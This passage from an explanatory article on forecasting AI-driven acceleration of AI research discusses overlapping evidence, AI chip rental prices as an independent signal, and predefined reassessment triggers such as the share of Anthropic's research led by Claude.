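Other findings overlap only in part. Staff may report a large gain because they see AI writing nearly all their code, so a poll partly repeats the usage rate. Forecasters can correct for this by estimating how likely the poll result would be given the code share. In the example, this might raise the self-report's likelihood at a pace of 1.1 from 15% to 20%. The final average would fall only from 1.58 to 1.57, because the self-report was already weak evidence. Overlap with the slope would matter more.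 METR's overall judgment of "about twice as fast" drew partly on the slope, so a forecaster should use only one of the two.

Evidence from outside the companies is more likely to be independent. Todd suggests watching the price of renting AI chips, which should rise if AI labour becomes more valuable. That price used to fall by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Employees' opinions and companies' choices of benchmark don't affect it, but demand from ordinary customers does, so it is weak evidence about research in particular.

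### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals and deciding beforehand which observations would call for a reassessment, which makes unwelcome evidence harder to explain away. Todd did this in spring by listing questions for the next three months, including whether the next one or two major models would also be above trend on the capability index. The scores METR saw for Anthropic's later models suggest that those models were above trend, though Todd could not have known this from public releases.

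A trigger also needs an exact definition. Sarma and colleagues propose one that is met when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If only work that AI leads counts, Anthropic was about halfway to this trigger in August, when Claude led 26% of the work. If work that staff and Claude do together also counts, the share was more than 90%, and the company had already passed the trigger.
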